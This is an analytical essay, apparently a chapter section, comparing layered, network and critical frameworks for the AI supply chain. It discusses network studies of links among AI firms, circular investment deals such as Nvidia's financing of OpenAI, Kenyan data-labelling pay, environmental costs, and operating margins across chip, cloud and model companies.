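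### Specialists and standard interfaces

The strongest evidence against the integration view is the success of companies that stay in one layer. TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix are among the 20 giants that Frost and colleagues identify, and they supply critical inputs without necessarily expanding into cloud, data, models or applications.

A supplier can benefit from staying out of the next layer. TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and AMD, which compete with each other. If TSMC also sold its own AI chips, both customers would have reason to worry about sharing their designs with it. A specialist can also spread its fixed costs over a whole industry, while a factory that serves only its owner must recover them from that company's sales.

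These companies show that a firm can be powerful without integrating, but their position is unusual because each makes something that few or no others can. A start-up that sells one of many similar writing assistants is also a specialist, but it has little protection if Microsoft includes one in its office software.

Another objection is that integration may be temporary. New industries often lack agreed ways to connect their parts, so a firm that makes several parts itself has an advantage until standards appear. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with the history of computers, where the decisive standard was the instruction set, the list of operations a processor makes available to software. Before instruction sets, programmers had to rewrite all their software for every new processor. Afterwards, a company could redesign a processor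 and existing programs would still run. Intel and AMD processors have different internal designs, but both run programs written for the x86 instruction set, including some that are four decades old.

Such standards are beginning to emerge in AI. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how an AI agent connects to outside tools, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) specifies how agents communicate with each other. A company that linked its calendar and customer database to an agent through MCP could, in principle, replace the model and keep the links. That would reduce the advantage of a supplier that offers the model, calendar and database together.

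Lin and colleagues, whose paper is a conceptual survey with no new experiments, think AI still lacks an equivalent of the instruction set. The new protocols also don't cover other connections, such as the one between CUDA and Nvidia's chips, although Intel's OneAPI and OpenAI's Triton offer programmers alternatives. Even a successful standard may not spread power widely. Standard interfaces let different companies make the processors, operating systems and applications for personal computers, yet Intel dominated processors and Microsoft dominated operating systems for decades.

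## The network view: relationships matter more than layers

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI gave it rights that a table of market shares would not have shown. Supporters of the network view argue from cases like this that an organisation's position depends mostly on whom it deals with and on what terms, and that its layer is only a rough guide. Suppose two start-ups in the same layer sell similar legal software. One can choose among four cloud providers and could switch next month. The other could not, because it has promised to spend 200 million dollars over five years on its largest investor's cloud services.

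Cen and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in a study from November 2026. They argue that researchers understand the layers of the AI stack fairly well but know little about how models, data, compute, money and staff move between particular organisations. Their main contribution is a public dataset of those links.

### Organisations as nodes, relationships as edges

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, and a set of lines that join them, called edges. Cen and colleagues write the AI supply chain as

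G = (V, E)

where V is the set of organisations and E is the set of links between them. An edge (u, v) normally runs from the organisation that provides something to the one that receives it, so Nvidia's sale of chips to Meta is an edge from Nvidia to Meta. An investment runs from the investor to the company that gets the money. A partnership has no direction, so the graph contains both (u, v) and (v, u).

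One organisation is then upstream of another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. This definition works well for a simple chain, such as ASML selling machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to Meta.

Upstream and downstream can't be told apart when the arrows form a loop. Suppose firm A invests in firm B, B invests in C, and C invests in A. The arrows from A lead to B and then to C, so A is upstream of both. But the arrows from B lead to C and then to A, so B is also upstream of A. Each firm is both upstream and downstream of the other two, so the three can't be arranged in layers with all the arrows pointing the same way. The amounts invested might still show who depends on whom, for example if A invested a billion dollars in B and C invested only a million in A, but the graph doesn't include them.

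A relationship between two companies can run in both directions, as it does between ASML and the French model developer Mistral. In September 2025 ASML invested 1.3 billion euros in Mistral for a stake of about 11 per cent, and the two agreed to explore using Mistral's models in ASML's products and operations. ASML is as far upstream as any company in the chip industry, but as a user of Mistral's models it would be downstream of Mistral.

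### Earlier maps with other kinds of node

*Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), the forerunner of this work, mapped datasets, models and applications rather than organisations. Each is a node, and an edge between two nodes means that developers needed one to build the other. The first version had 262 nodes from 63 organisations. In a later paper of the same name, Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2024) reported 568 nodes from 117 organisations, and said that Britain's competition authority was using the map to track open and closed models.

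One path on the map by Bommasani and colleagues runs from LAION-5B, a collection of images from the web, to the image generator Stable Diffusion, and then to an image-editing tool. If a dataset turns out to contain illegal material, investigators can use a map like this to see which models and products to check. But developers don't disclose everything, and the researchers use the term "dark matter" for assets that must exist but that nobody outside the company can describe, such as the data behind GPT-4.

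*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) also uses models and datasets as nodes, partly to study how upstream choices limit what downstream developers can do. It points out that a developer usually knows its direct suppliers but not how those suppliers are connected to each other. For example, a hospital might test an adapted model on a dataset without knowing that the original developer had trained on it, and so overestimate how well the model works. The network can also contain loops, as when a model generates articles that its developer later collects as training data.

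*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects that developers commonly use to build AI systems, and finds that they depend on 11,508 software packages. In early 2026, attackers compromised one dependency of LiteLLM, a popular tool, and used it to publish a version of LiteLLM that stole cloud passwords. A package like that may have no investors, contracts or press coverage, so a map of organisations could omit it even if it is essential to thousands of companies.

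### How Cen and colleagues collected the links

They began with 36 companies and research groups, which they call major model providers. The list includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but also Nvidia and the data company Snowflake. An automated program then worked through four steps:

1. For each provider and each month from November 2022, it searched Google for the provider's name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "acquisition". It also ran separate searches of TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance.
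2. It downloaded the pages it could open. A language model read each page twice and listed every relationship between two named parties, with a quotation as evidence.
3. The language model labelled each relationship by type, direction, status and layer. The types include investment, supply, partnership, ownership and regulation.
4. The program merged different names for the same organisation, such as DeepMind and Alphabet, which both became Google. It removed individual people, rivalries and relationships that a page described as over, and any organisation with fewer than three relationships.

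Multiple pages reporting the same type of relationship between the same two organisations in the same month counted as one edge. The filtered network has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 edges, and covers the period to the end of October 2026.

The researchers checked a random sample of 50 relationships by hand. They compared the article's title, both names, the type and the status with the original page, and 45 matched on every field. They could not check four because the page had disappeared, had changed or was in Russian. The remaining one labelled an investment as proposed when the article described it as complete.

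That is one error in 46 relationships, a good result, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be as high as about 11 per cent. The check did not cover the direction of each link, which is important for deciding who is upstream. It also couldn't measure how many relationships the program had missed.

Missing relationships are probably the larger problem. The program searched in English, from San Francisco, for news about 36 organisations. A contract between ASML and one of its suppliers would enter the data only if one of these searches found a page mentioning it. Chinese firms are on the starting list, but the program found mostly English-language coverage of them. The data omit private deals, and companies may exaggerate in press releases. Cen and colleagues acknowledge these biases and say they skew all the rankings.

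### Counting links and weighing them

The simplest measure of an organisation's importance in a network is its degree, the number of links it has. Cen and colleagues calculated degree for established relationships, leaving out regulation, lobbying, disputes and incidents. Google came first with 1,345, followed by Nvidia with 1,163, Microsoft with 1,031, OpenAI with 981 and Anthropic with 771.

All top 15 organisations are on the starting list of 36, and the program searched for Google under two names, "Google AI" and "DeepMind". The ranking is therefore poor evidence that model developers are more central than organisations that were not on the list, such as TSMC or Oracle. Comparisons between two organisations on the list, such as Nvidia and Mistral, are fairer.

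Degree treats a link to Microsoft and a link to a tiny start-up as equal. PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, gives more weight to links from organisations that themselves score highly. In its standard form, the score of organisation v is

PR(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(u)/L(u)

where the sum covers every organisation u with an arrow to v, L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, N is the number of organisations, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. In effect, each organisation divides most of its score equally among those its arrows point to.

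OpenAI had the highest PageRank at 0.051, ahead of Nvidia and Google at 0.044 each. Cen and colleagues interpret a high PageRank as a sign that a company is well placed among other influential organisations. But the arrows mostly run from suppliers and investors to recipients, so companies score higher mainly by receiving supplies or investment. The figures for supply links fit this reading. When only those links are counted, Nvidia has nearly as many as OpenAI, 275 against 311, but its PageRank is only a third as high. A high PageRank may therefore mean that a company is powerful, or only that it depends on many powerful suppliers.

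The direction of the links also complicates the full ranking. In the data, a "one-sided dependency" is a link where one organisation builds on another's product without any deal between them, and the arrow runs from the user to the supplier. For example, SK Hynix uses Nvidia's software to simulate its memory factories, so the arrow points from SK Hynix to Nvidia. Supply links run the other way, so any measure that follows arrows across both types mixes up who provides and who receives.

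### What changes when direction counts

To find out who is upstream, Cen and colleagues used a measure called SpringRank on supply links alone, which avoids that problem. SpringRank gives each organisation a height, and treats each link as a spring that tries to hold the supplier exactly one level above the customer. If s is an organisation's height, the method looks for the heights that minimise

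½ × Σ (s(u) − s(v) − 1)²

over all links from a supplier u to a customer v. In a chain where A supplies B and B supplies C, the heights 1, 0 and −1 satisfy both springs perfectly. If C also supplies A, the best the method can do is to give all three the same height. SpringRank can therefore handle loops, but it treats the firms in a perfectly even loop as equals.

| Position | All supply links | Height | Links that involve models | Height |
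|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | TSMC | 1.60 | Together AI | 0.90 |
| | Groq | 1.41 | Amazon | 0.89 |
| | Crusoe | 1.25 | Nvidia | 0.84 |
| | GMI Cloud | 1.19 | Cohere | 0.76 |
| | IREN | 1.16 | Alibaba | 0.68 |
| | Broadcom | 1.14 | Anthropic | 0.68 |
| Lowest | US federal agencies | −0.70 | US federal agencies | −0.45 |
| | India | −0.74 | Apple | −0.48 |
| | United States | −0.79 | US military | −0.51 |

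Google, Nvidia and Microsoft have the most links, but none of them is in the top six for supply as a whole. TSMC ranks first, and the other five are the chip designers Groq and Broadcom and the data-centre operators Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN. Governments rank at the bottom because they mostly buy.

This is roughly the order that the upstream view predicts, but a high rank doesn't necessarily mean a company has power. GMI Cloud and IREN rent out computing on Nvidia's chips, and few people would say they have more control over AI than Nvidia. A company that often appears in the news as a seller and rarely as a buyer will score highly, even if customers could easily replace it. In the model ranking, Together AI, which mostly hosts other developers' models, is above Anthropic, which develops its own.

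ASML supplies TSMC and should be above it, but is absent from the list. The ranking includes only organisations with at least 50 links, and ASML probably appears too rarely in news about model developers to reach that number. The network is least reliable at the far upstream end, where the most important chokepoints are according to the upstream view.

### Communities that cut across layers

The best evidence for the network view comes from groups of organisations that deal mainly with one another. Cen and colleagues found these groups with the Louvain algorithm, which sorts organisations into communities that have more internal links than expected by chance.

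One community contains OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip designer AMD, the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. Another contains Anthropic, Amazon, Salesforce, Palantir and American federal agencies. Each community stretches from computing to applications. OpenAI and Anthropic do similar work in the same layers but have different partners. These links suggest that financial trouble at Oracle would affect OpenAI sooner than Anthropic, which a list of the organisations in each layer would not show.

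The communities are closely connected, with about 55 per cent of edges running between them. The algorithm puts each organisation in exactly one community, which hides some important ties. For example, it separates Anthropic and Google, although they are linked in 44 different months, more than any other pair except Microsoft and OpenAI. Members of the same community are not always allies. One community contains DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the United States, probably because regulation counts as a link.

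Cen and colleagues then counted each organisation's neighbours in other communities, treating a high count as a sign of a possible chokepoint. Google has 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and Nvidia 443. In a separate analysis of chips and compute, Nvidia has 165 and AMD is second with 48. Cen and colleagues conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of these organisations.

That seems right for an outage or a security breach, which could affect many customers at once. It is less convincing for supply, because the measure ignores whether customers could find a substitute. TSMC ranks only eighth for chips and compute, with 27 neighbours in other communities, even though Nvidia would struggle to make its best chips without it.

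### Concentration of links

The researchers also used the HHI and the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly companies share the links. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every company has the same number of links and 1 if one company has them all. The last column of the table gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce each HHI.

| Type of link | Companies | Gini | Share of the top 10% | HHI (out of 10,000) | Equal-sized equivalents |
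|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80% | 200 | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 73% | 120 | 83 |
| Supply | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79% | 250 | 40 |
| Chips and compute | 740 | 0.881 | 86% | 540 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 85% | 360 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71% | 260 | 38 |

Chips and compute are the most concentrated on all of these measures, with models close behind. The HHI figures are based on shares of reported links, so although they look low, they can't be judged against the thresholds that competition authorities apply to shares of sales.

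A company's share also depends on how often journalists write about it, because the network adds another edge for the same relationship in every month that a document mentions it. Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment link in 48 months, a partnership link in 47 and a supply link in 39, which gives them at least 134 edges. A large contract that the press covered once gives one edge.

Cen and colleagues note that the 28 equal-sized equivalents for models are fewer than their 36 starting organisations. They take this as a sign that the model layer is fairly concentrated and that their coverage of it is good. A simpler possible explanation is that a search for news about 36 organisations will produce a network dominated by roughly that many, whatever the market is like.

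They report that concentration has risen since the end of 2023, even though more companies have joined the network. The Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10 per cent both rose. But they also report a rise in the number of equal-sized equivalents, which means that the links became less concentrated as measured by the HHI.

The Gini and the number of equal-sized equivalents can rise together. If ten companies hold equal shares of all the links, the Gini is 0 and there are ten equal-sized equivalents. If 20 companies later share almost all the links equally and another 180 have hardly any, the Gini rises to about 0.9 and the number of equivalents rises to about 20. The dominant group has doubled, and the gap between it and everyone else has widened. Something similar has probably happened here, so the data is better evidence of growing inequality among AI companies than of a shrinking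 group at the top.

### Circular investment

Stack diagrams are worst at showing relationships in which money flows in a loop. The trade publication Built In defines circular financing as an arrangement in which a company's suppliers are also major investors in it, so the money they invest returns to them when the company buys from them.

Cen and colleagues searched their data and found several loops. In one of them, Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy 250 billion dollars of Microsoft's cloud services. In another, Meta paid 14.3 billion dollars for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data. Scale AI was working for Google, and Google's cloud division had a 10 billion dollar contract with Meta.

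A loop on the map doesn't prove that the same money went all the way round. Microsoft's stake in G42 is tiny compared with OpenAI's promise to Microsoft, and G42 and MGX have other sources of money. The links in the Meta loop come from documents eight months apart, so they may never have all existed at the same time. Cen and colleagues present these cases as examples and don't estimate how common loops are.

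An invented case shows why a supplier might want such a deal. A chipmaker invests 100 million dollars in a start-up, which spends 60 million of it on the chipmaker's products. Those chips cost 18 million to make. The chipmaker has therefore acquired a 100 million dollar stake for a net outlay of

100 − 60 + 18 = 58 million dollars

and it also reports 60 million dollars of extra sales. The American Prospect (2026) describes a further step in deals between cloud companies and start-ups, in which the extra sales support the investor's share price and so help to justify the next investment.

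The chipmaker's risks are now linked. If the start-up fails, the chipmaker's stake becomes worthless and the orders stop at the same time. The start-up may also spend carelessly. An ordinary investor would press it to keep its computing bills low, but *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that this discipline disappears when the investor is also the supplier. That is probably too strong, because start-ups such as Anthropic have other investors who gain nothing from a large cloud bill.

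The arrangement can be sound if people outside the loop pay enough for the start-up's product, because the supplier has then helped a good customer grow sooner. The AI Now Institute's *Investigate Circular Spending Deals Across the AI Supply Chain* asks American policymakers to define where a sound investment becomes "round-tripping", a sham trade that companies use to inflate their results. A map can show investigators where to look, but they would need the companies' accounts to tell the two apart.

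The Bank for International Settlements has measured how common such deals are. Lee (2026), in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on circular deals, reports the results of its October 2026 bulletin, which covers 972 investment links among 1,246 AI firms. From 2021 to 2025, 55.2 per cent of the money invested in AI firms came from other AI firms. Where one AI firm invested in another, the two also had a supply relationship in 16.1 per cent of cases by number, but in 46.4 per cent by value. The average investment between firms that also traded was therefore about four and a half times as large as the average of the others:

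(46.4 / 16.1) ÷ (53.6 / 83.9) ≈ 4.5

Circular investment accounts for nearly half of the money that AI firms invest in each other but only a small share of the links between them, so counting links understates its importance.

### One link, four different amounts

Nvidia's financing of OpenAI shows how much a single edge can leave out. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to 100 billion dollars, and OpenAI committed to filling new data centres with millions of Nvidia's chips, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). The agreement was only a letter of intent. By February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive was describing the 100 billion as "never a commitment" (*Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*, The News International, 2026).

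Cen and colleagues found 31 documents about the investment from that month. The amount was up to 100 billion dollars in one and roughly 20 billion in another. Reports emerged in July that Nvidia would guarantee 250 billion dollars so that OpenAI could lease a data centre. The guarantee Nvidia signed in August had a limit of 105 billion, according to Lee. Under a guarantee, unlike an investment, Nvidia pays only if OpenAI doesn't.

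*LLM Latent Edge Measurement* (2026) uses a language model to score the strength of each tie in a network of 42 companies, based on their official disclosures rather than the news. The strongest tie, at 0.73, is between Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave, whose GPUs all come from Nvidia. These scores separate close ties from passing mentions, which counting documents can't do reliably. But a high score can mean rivalry as well as dependence. Two pairs of direct competitors also score highly, AMD and Intel at 0.67 and Amazon and Microsoft at 0.64.

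## The critical view: value chains leave out labour, environment and non-monetary value

Cen and colleagues removed individual people from their network of AI organisations, so an individual data labeller could not appear in it. Supporters of the critical view think omissions like this are common and distort the results. An analyst who follows contracts and revenue sees a data worker mainly as a cost, and may overlook a village whose river is polluted by a refinery because the village doesn't buy or sell anything in the AI stack. This approach also leaves out benefits that nobody pays for.

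These omissions affect who appears to gain from AI. Suppose a refinery saves 1 million dollars a year by dumping waste that does 3 million dollars of damage to nearby farms. A table of margins would show the refinery doing better, even though the refinery and the farms together are 2 million dollars worse off.

### A policy term without a definition

Lorente traces the phrase "AI value chain" in European policy to a 2020 European Commission white paper. Every draft of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, used the phrase, and the OECD also adopted it. Porter had specified which activities belong in a value chain, but Lorente found no comparable account for AI. People also confuse the term with the "machine learning value chain", which describes how a business fits machine learning into its operations.

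The policy researchers Engler and Renda came closest to a definition in 2022, describing the AI value chain as the organisational process of developing an AI system and putting it into use. Their stages run from defining a problem and collecting data to training, testing and deployment. Lorente objects that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't need to define a problem first. The later stages can also overlap. ChatGPT, for example, gained a million users within five days of its release, and Lorente suggests that OpenAI used the period when it was free as a large test before the technology went into a Microsoft product.

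### The triple helix

Lorente proposes replacing the chain with three strands that work in parallel: data, architecture (the algorithms and model design) and compute. A developer planning a larger model has to find more data and more compute at the same time, and the compute supplier contributes to training, testing and everyday use. Lorente draws the strands as a triple helix that twists upwards through time, surrounded by the politics, funding and public attitudes of each period.

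The analysis has three stages:

1. An "ontology" lists the people and organisations involved at one moment and the relations between them, including those outside the market.
2. A "kinematic account" follows how each strand and its surroundings changed.
3. A "dynamic account" proposes what drove the changes, such as investment, regulation or cheaper computing.

The "AI winters", periods when progress and funding stalled, show why the last two stages are separate. A kinematic account would describe how algorithms were ahead of the available data and computers. A dynamic account would also include the promises that researchers made while competing for money and couldn't keep, and how a lack of demand or public acceptance can also stop progress.

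Lorente also wants analysts to count value that has no price, and borrows a thought experiment from Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture. Two societies are identical except that one has Wikipedia. Volunteers write it and readers pay nothing, so both societies have the same GDP. The thought experiment overstates the problem a little, because people who learn from Wikipedia may do their paid work better, and GDP would include that. But GDP does miss the pleasure and understanding that readers gain outside work, and the same applies to a free chatbot.

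The objection to sequences is strong against Engler and Renda's stages and against Billones and colleagues' version of the chain, in which each layer passes its output to the next. It is much weaker against a stack ordered by dependence, which already allows a model to need compute at every stage. The triple helix itself has no strand for labour, so data workers appear only if the analyst thinks to list them in the first stage. Lorente describes the method without carrying out a full analysis, so it is hard to tell whether it would reveal value that a careful study of layers would miss.

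### Using the chain to look for harm

*The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2023) redefines a value chain as any regular pattern of exchange through which people and organisations create value together, though each participant may value the result differently. It describes a supply chain as a one-way flow towards the consumer, while a value chain also includes money and knowledge that flow back upstream, and materials such as water, energy and minerals.

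If a developer trains an image generator on an artist's pictures, a supply chain map shows the pictures moving downstream and ends with the person who uses the generator. Attard-Frost and Widder would also ask whether the artist agreed and what the artist received in return.

To find such concerns systematically, they took an existing list of ethical issues in AI, which includes 30 sub-types of possible harm as well as benefits. For each issue, they recorded who was involved and what resources changed hands. They then searched for sources until they could illustrate every item, collecting 67 in total. For example, Clearview AI collected billions of images from sites such as Facebook and YouTube for facial recognition software that thousands of police forces have used. A reader can trace a police officer's search back to the company, the websites and the people in the photographs, and ask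 at each point who could have prevented the harm.

The review is useful as a checklist, but it can't show which harms are common or serious, because the researchers looked for examples of every item on their list and stopped when they had them. They describe it as illustrative. Their most specific finding is that companies writing about responsible AI mostly discuss software, and that the EU and Canadian legal frameworks of the time set requirements for data and models but none for hardware.

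### One speaker, from the mine to the waste dump

*Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) begins with hardware, following one product, Amazon's Echo smart speaker, through its "birth, life and death". Its diagram runs from the Earth's crust through mines, smelters, component factories, assembly lines and container ships to the customer's home, then on to recycling shops and landfill. Another part covers the data centre and the people who prepare training data, from salaried engineers to online pieceworkers.

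The diagram lists hazards for workers and the environment at different stages. For example, refining one ton of rare earth elements produces about 75 cubic metres of acidic waste water and about a ton of radioactive residue. The diagram also gives the user several roles. An Echo owner is a customer, but also supplies voice recordings and helps correct the system by rephrasing questions it got wrong. An ordinary stack diagram shows the user only at the top, as a buyer, and usually leaves out what happens to the machines after use.

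A scale of monthly pay runs down one side of the diagram, with Congolese miners and Indian waste workers near the bottom and American executives near the top. Crawford and Joler cite Amnesty International's finding that cobalt miners earned about a dollar a day, and calculate that a child working in such a mine would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, made in one day in early 2018. The comparison is uneven because the figure for Bezos comes from an index of billionaires' wealth, so it mostly reflects a rising share price rather than pay. The link between cobalt mining and AI is also loose, since the Echo runs on mains power, with a battery base as an extra, and phones and electric cars use lithium batteries too.

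The two researchers admit that a full accounting of the harms is "almost impossible". Intel, which had over 19,000 suppliers in more than 100 countries, needed more than four years to make sure its processors contained no Congolese tantalum, a metal used in electronics. If a company with access to its own records needs that long for one metal, outsiders can't expect to trace all of them. The diagram is therefore good evidence that these harms occur in the supply chains of such products, but it doesn't show how much harm one more speaker causes.

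### What one "data" box contained

Data labelling is easier to document, because a single contract can cover the whole job. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four workers. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-3, tended to produce violent, sexist and racist text. To stop ChatGPT from doing the same, OpenAI wanted to train a second AI system to detect such text, which required labelled examples. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company, whose employees in Kenya read and labelled them. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide.

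The three contracts were worth about 200,000 dollars in total and covered around three dozen workers. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama 12.50 dollars an hour. Most of the workers were junior labellers with a basic salary of about 170 dollars a month, plus about 70 dollars for dealing with explicit material. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was 1.52 dollars an hour at the time. Sama disputed several points:

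| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | 1.32 to 2 dollars | 1.46 to 3.74 dollars |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

On the first set of figures, workers took home 11 to 16 per cent of what OpenAI paid for their time, or 12 to 30 per cent on Sama's figures. Some of the difference was tax, and Sama said the price also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checks and team leaders.

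A stack diagram reduces all this to an arrow from "data" to "models". An analyst who knew the price would see that the input was cheap, but not how Sama divided the money or that all four workers Perrigo interviewed described lasting mental harm. Neither company would normally record that harm as a cost. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Courts can turn such harm into a business cost, though usually much later. In November 2026 Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

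Once someone has recorded the workers' low pay, layered analysis can help explain it in market terms. Like gallium, the labels cost little compared with the product they were used for. But gallium has few producers, whereas OpenAI could probably have found other people to label text, so the workers had almost no bargaining power.

Ending the work had drawbacks for the workers too. Sama cancelled it in February 2022, eight months early. Most of the labellers moved to other projects without the monthly bonus, and the others lost their jobs. One employee recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families".

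Conditions like these persist. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that data labellers in Kenya often earn just a few dollars a day. The Data Labelers Association there is campaigning for better pay and mental health care, and against strict non-disclosure agreements, which presumably make the work harder to study. In December 2026, platforms were advertising 24 to 300 dollars an hour for experts in law, medicine and finance to train AI, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covers jobs open to US residents. Because pay varies so widely, an average wage for the "data" layer would describe neither group.

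### Costs that fall on a data centre's neighbours

Data centres have a similar problem with electricity and water. Attard-Frost and Widder list carbon emissions and the depletion of fresh water among the harms of AI infrastructure. A site the size of xAI's Colossus can greatly increase local demand for electricity.

Whether a local cost appears in a layered analysis can depend on who pays it. In a hypothetical example, a power company spends 90 million dollars on new lines for one data centre. If it charges the data centre, the 90 million counts as a cost of the cloud layer. If it instead spreads the cost equally over 300,000 local customers, each pays 300 dollars, and the cloud layer looks 90 million dollars more profitable.

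Water and air are even harder to account for, because companies often pay nothing to use them. If a data centre takes cooling water from a river that farmers also use, the farmers may lose part of a crop in a dry year. The company's accounts would not show this loss, so an analyst would have to measure the river and the harvest.

### Adding layers or adding measures

Defenders of layered frameworks can reply that analysts are free to add what is missing. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) makes energy a separate layer, alongside data, compute, models, and knowledge and evaluation. The approach comes from Elinor Ostrom, who showed how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without leaving them to the market or the state. Garrido-Merchán combines the five layers with eight functions from Ostrom's work, such as monitoring use and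 resolving conflicts, and treats carbon emissions from computing as a matter for collective decisions.

Jensen Huang's five-layer cake also has an energy layer, but Huang is concerned with whether there will be enough energy. Adding a layer therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will count the pollution. Labour fits even less well as a layer, since people work in every layer. It is probably better to keep the existing layers and record more about each one, such as wages, injuries, water use and waste.

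Adding harms to a layered framework can go too far. Six layers and 30 types of harm would give 180 boxes to fill, with no common unit. If one model supplier pays its labellers better and another uses less water, a customer can't use the boxes to choose between them. The HHI is crude, but a competition authority can apply it to hundreds of mergers in the same way. Crawford and Joler's diagram covers a single smart speaker, and comparing it with a rival's would mean making another diagram from scratch.

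Most decisions, however, require looking at only a few parts of the value chain. A company that buys labelled data can ask about labellers' pay, counselling and daily limits on disturbing material without tracing where any lithium came from. Attard-Frost and Widder recommend this kind of "ethical sourcing", in which buyers take some responsibility for conditions at their suppliers.

Minimum standards also avoid the need for a common unit, because a supplier has to meet each one separately. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted a treaty on gig work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it a major step and explains that it covers online data labelling and deals with pay, safety and the use of algorithms to manage workers. Governments still have to ratify the treaty, and because it is about work through digital platforms, it may not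 protect the direct employees of an outsourcing company like Sama.

The neglect of labour and the environment is therefore a fault of narrow frameworks, and analysts can correct it. Every framework, including the critics' own, groups unlike activities under one label. Lorente's data strand would put a Kenyan labeller together with a surgeon paid 300 dollars an hour, just as the "data" layer does. Under any framework, analysts who rank companies by several kinds of value must also decide how much each kind matters. Those who rank companies by profit alone have made that decision too, because they give every other kind of value a weight of zero.

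## Who earns the money at each layer

Companies can rank very differently by profit depending on which measure an analyst uses. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, had a profit margin of 62 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 on one measure and 6 per cent on another, and it made a loss after interest. An analyst therefore has to choose a measure of profit before working out which layer earns the most.

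### Counting each dollar once

Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI application. The application firm pays $50 of that to a model developer, which pays $30 to a cloud company, which pays $15 for chips. For simplicity, the chip maker has no suppliers.

| Firm | Revenue | Paid to its supplier | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application firm | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Model developer | 50 | 30 | 20 |
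| Cloud company | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Chip maker | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 195 | 95 | 100 |

The four firms together report 195 dollars of revenue, although the customer spent only 100. The 15 dollars for chips appears in all four firms' revenue. Value added, which is a firm's revenue minus what it pays other firms for inputs, avoids this double counting and always adds up to what the final customer paid.

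Total revenue also depends on ownership. If the cloud company bought the model developer, the 30-dollar payment between them would become an internal transfer, and total revenue would fall to 165 dollars. Nothing would change for the customer, and total value added would still be 100 dollars.

Chips are harder to account for because they last for years. Suppose the cloud company buys 60 dollars' worth of chips that will last four years. The chip maker records 60 dollars of revenue immediately, while the cloud company records 15 dollars of depreciation a year for four years. During a building boom, chip makers' revenue therefore depends on what cloud companies expect to sell later, as well as on what users pay now. Chip makers can earn large profits for several years before anyone knows whether their customers' purchases will pay off.

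### From revenue to return on capital

Value added isn't profit either, since a firm has to pay its staff out of it. The cloud company in the example has revenue of 30 dollars. Subtracting 15 dollars of chip depreciation leaves a gross profit of 15 dollars, or a gross margin of 50 per cent. If staff, research and marketing cost 11 dollars, its operating profit is 4 dollars, about 13 per cent of revenue. If it has 80 dollars tied up in chips and buildings, its return on capital is 5 per cent. If it had borrowed all 80 dollars at 8 per cent, the interest would be 6.40 dollars and the owners would lose money.

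Gross margin is a useful sign of whether a firm can charge well above its direct costs. But it makes model developers look more profitable than they are, because it usually excludes the cost of research and training for the next model. Profit before depreciation does the same for cloud companies, because it excludes the cost of chips, their main expense.

### What the companies report

The upstream layers have by far the highest operating margins. The figures below for Nvidia, TSMC and Amazon Web Services come from the companies' results for autumn 2025, so they are a year older than the rest. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

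| Layer | Company and quarter | Revenue | Operating result | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, to October 2025 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 63% |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, to September 2025 | 33.1 | 16.7 | 51% |
| General cloud | Amazon Web Services, to September 2025 | 33.0 | 11.4 | 35% |
| Specialist cloud | CoreWeave, to September 2026 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 6% |
| Models | Anthropic, to September 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% |
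| Models | OpenAI, to September 2026 | 10.0 | −10.9 (adjusted) | −109% |

TSMC also makes phone chips, and much of Amazon's cloud business is unrelated to AI. The table has no row for applications because many independent application developers are private, and large software companies often report AI products together with older ones. This is a serious gap for anyone testing the downstream view. Even so, the differences between chips and models are too large for a year's delay alone to explain.

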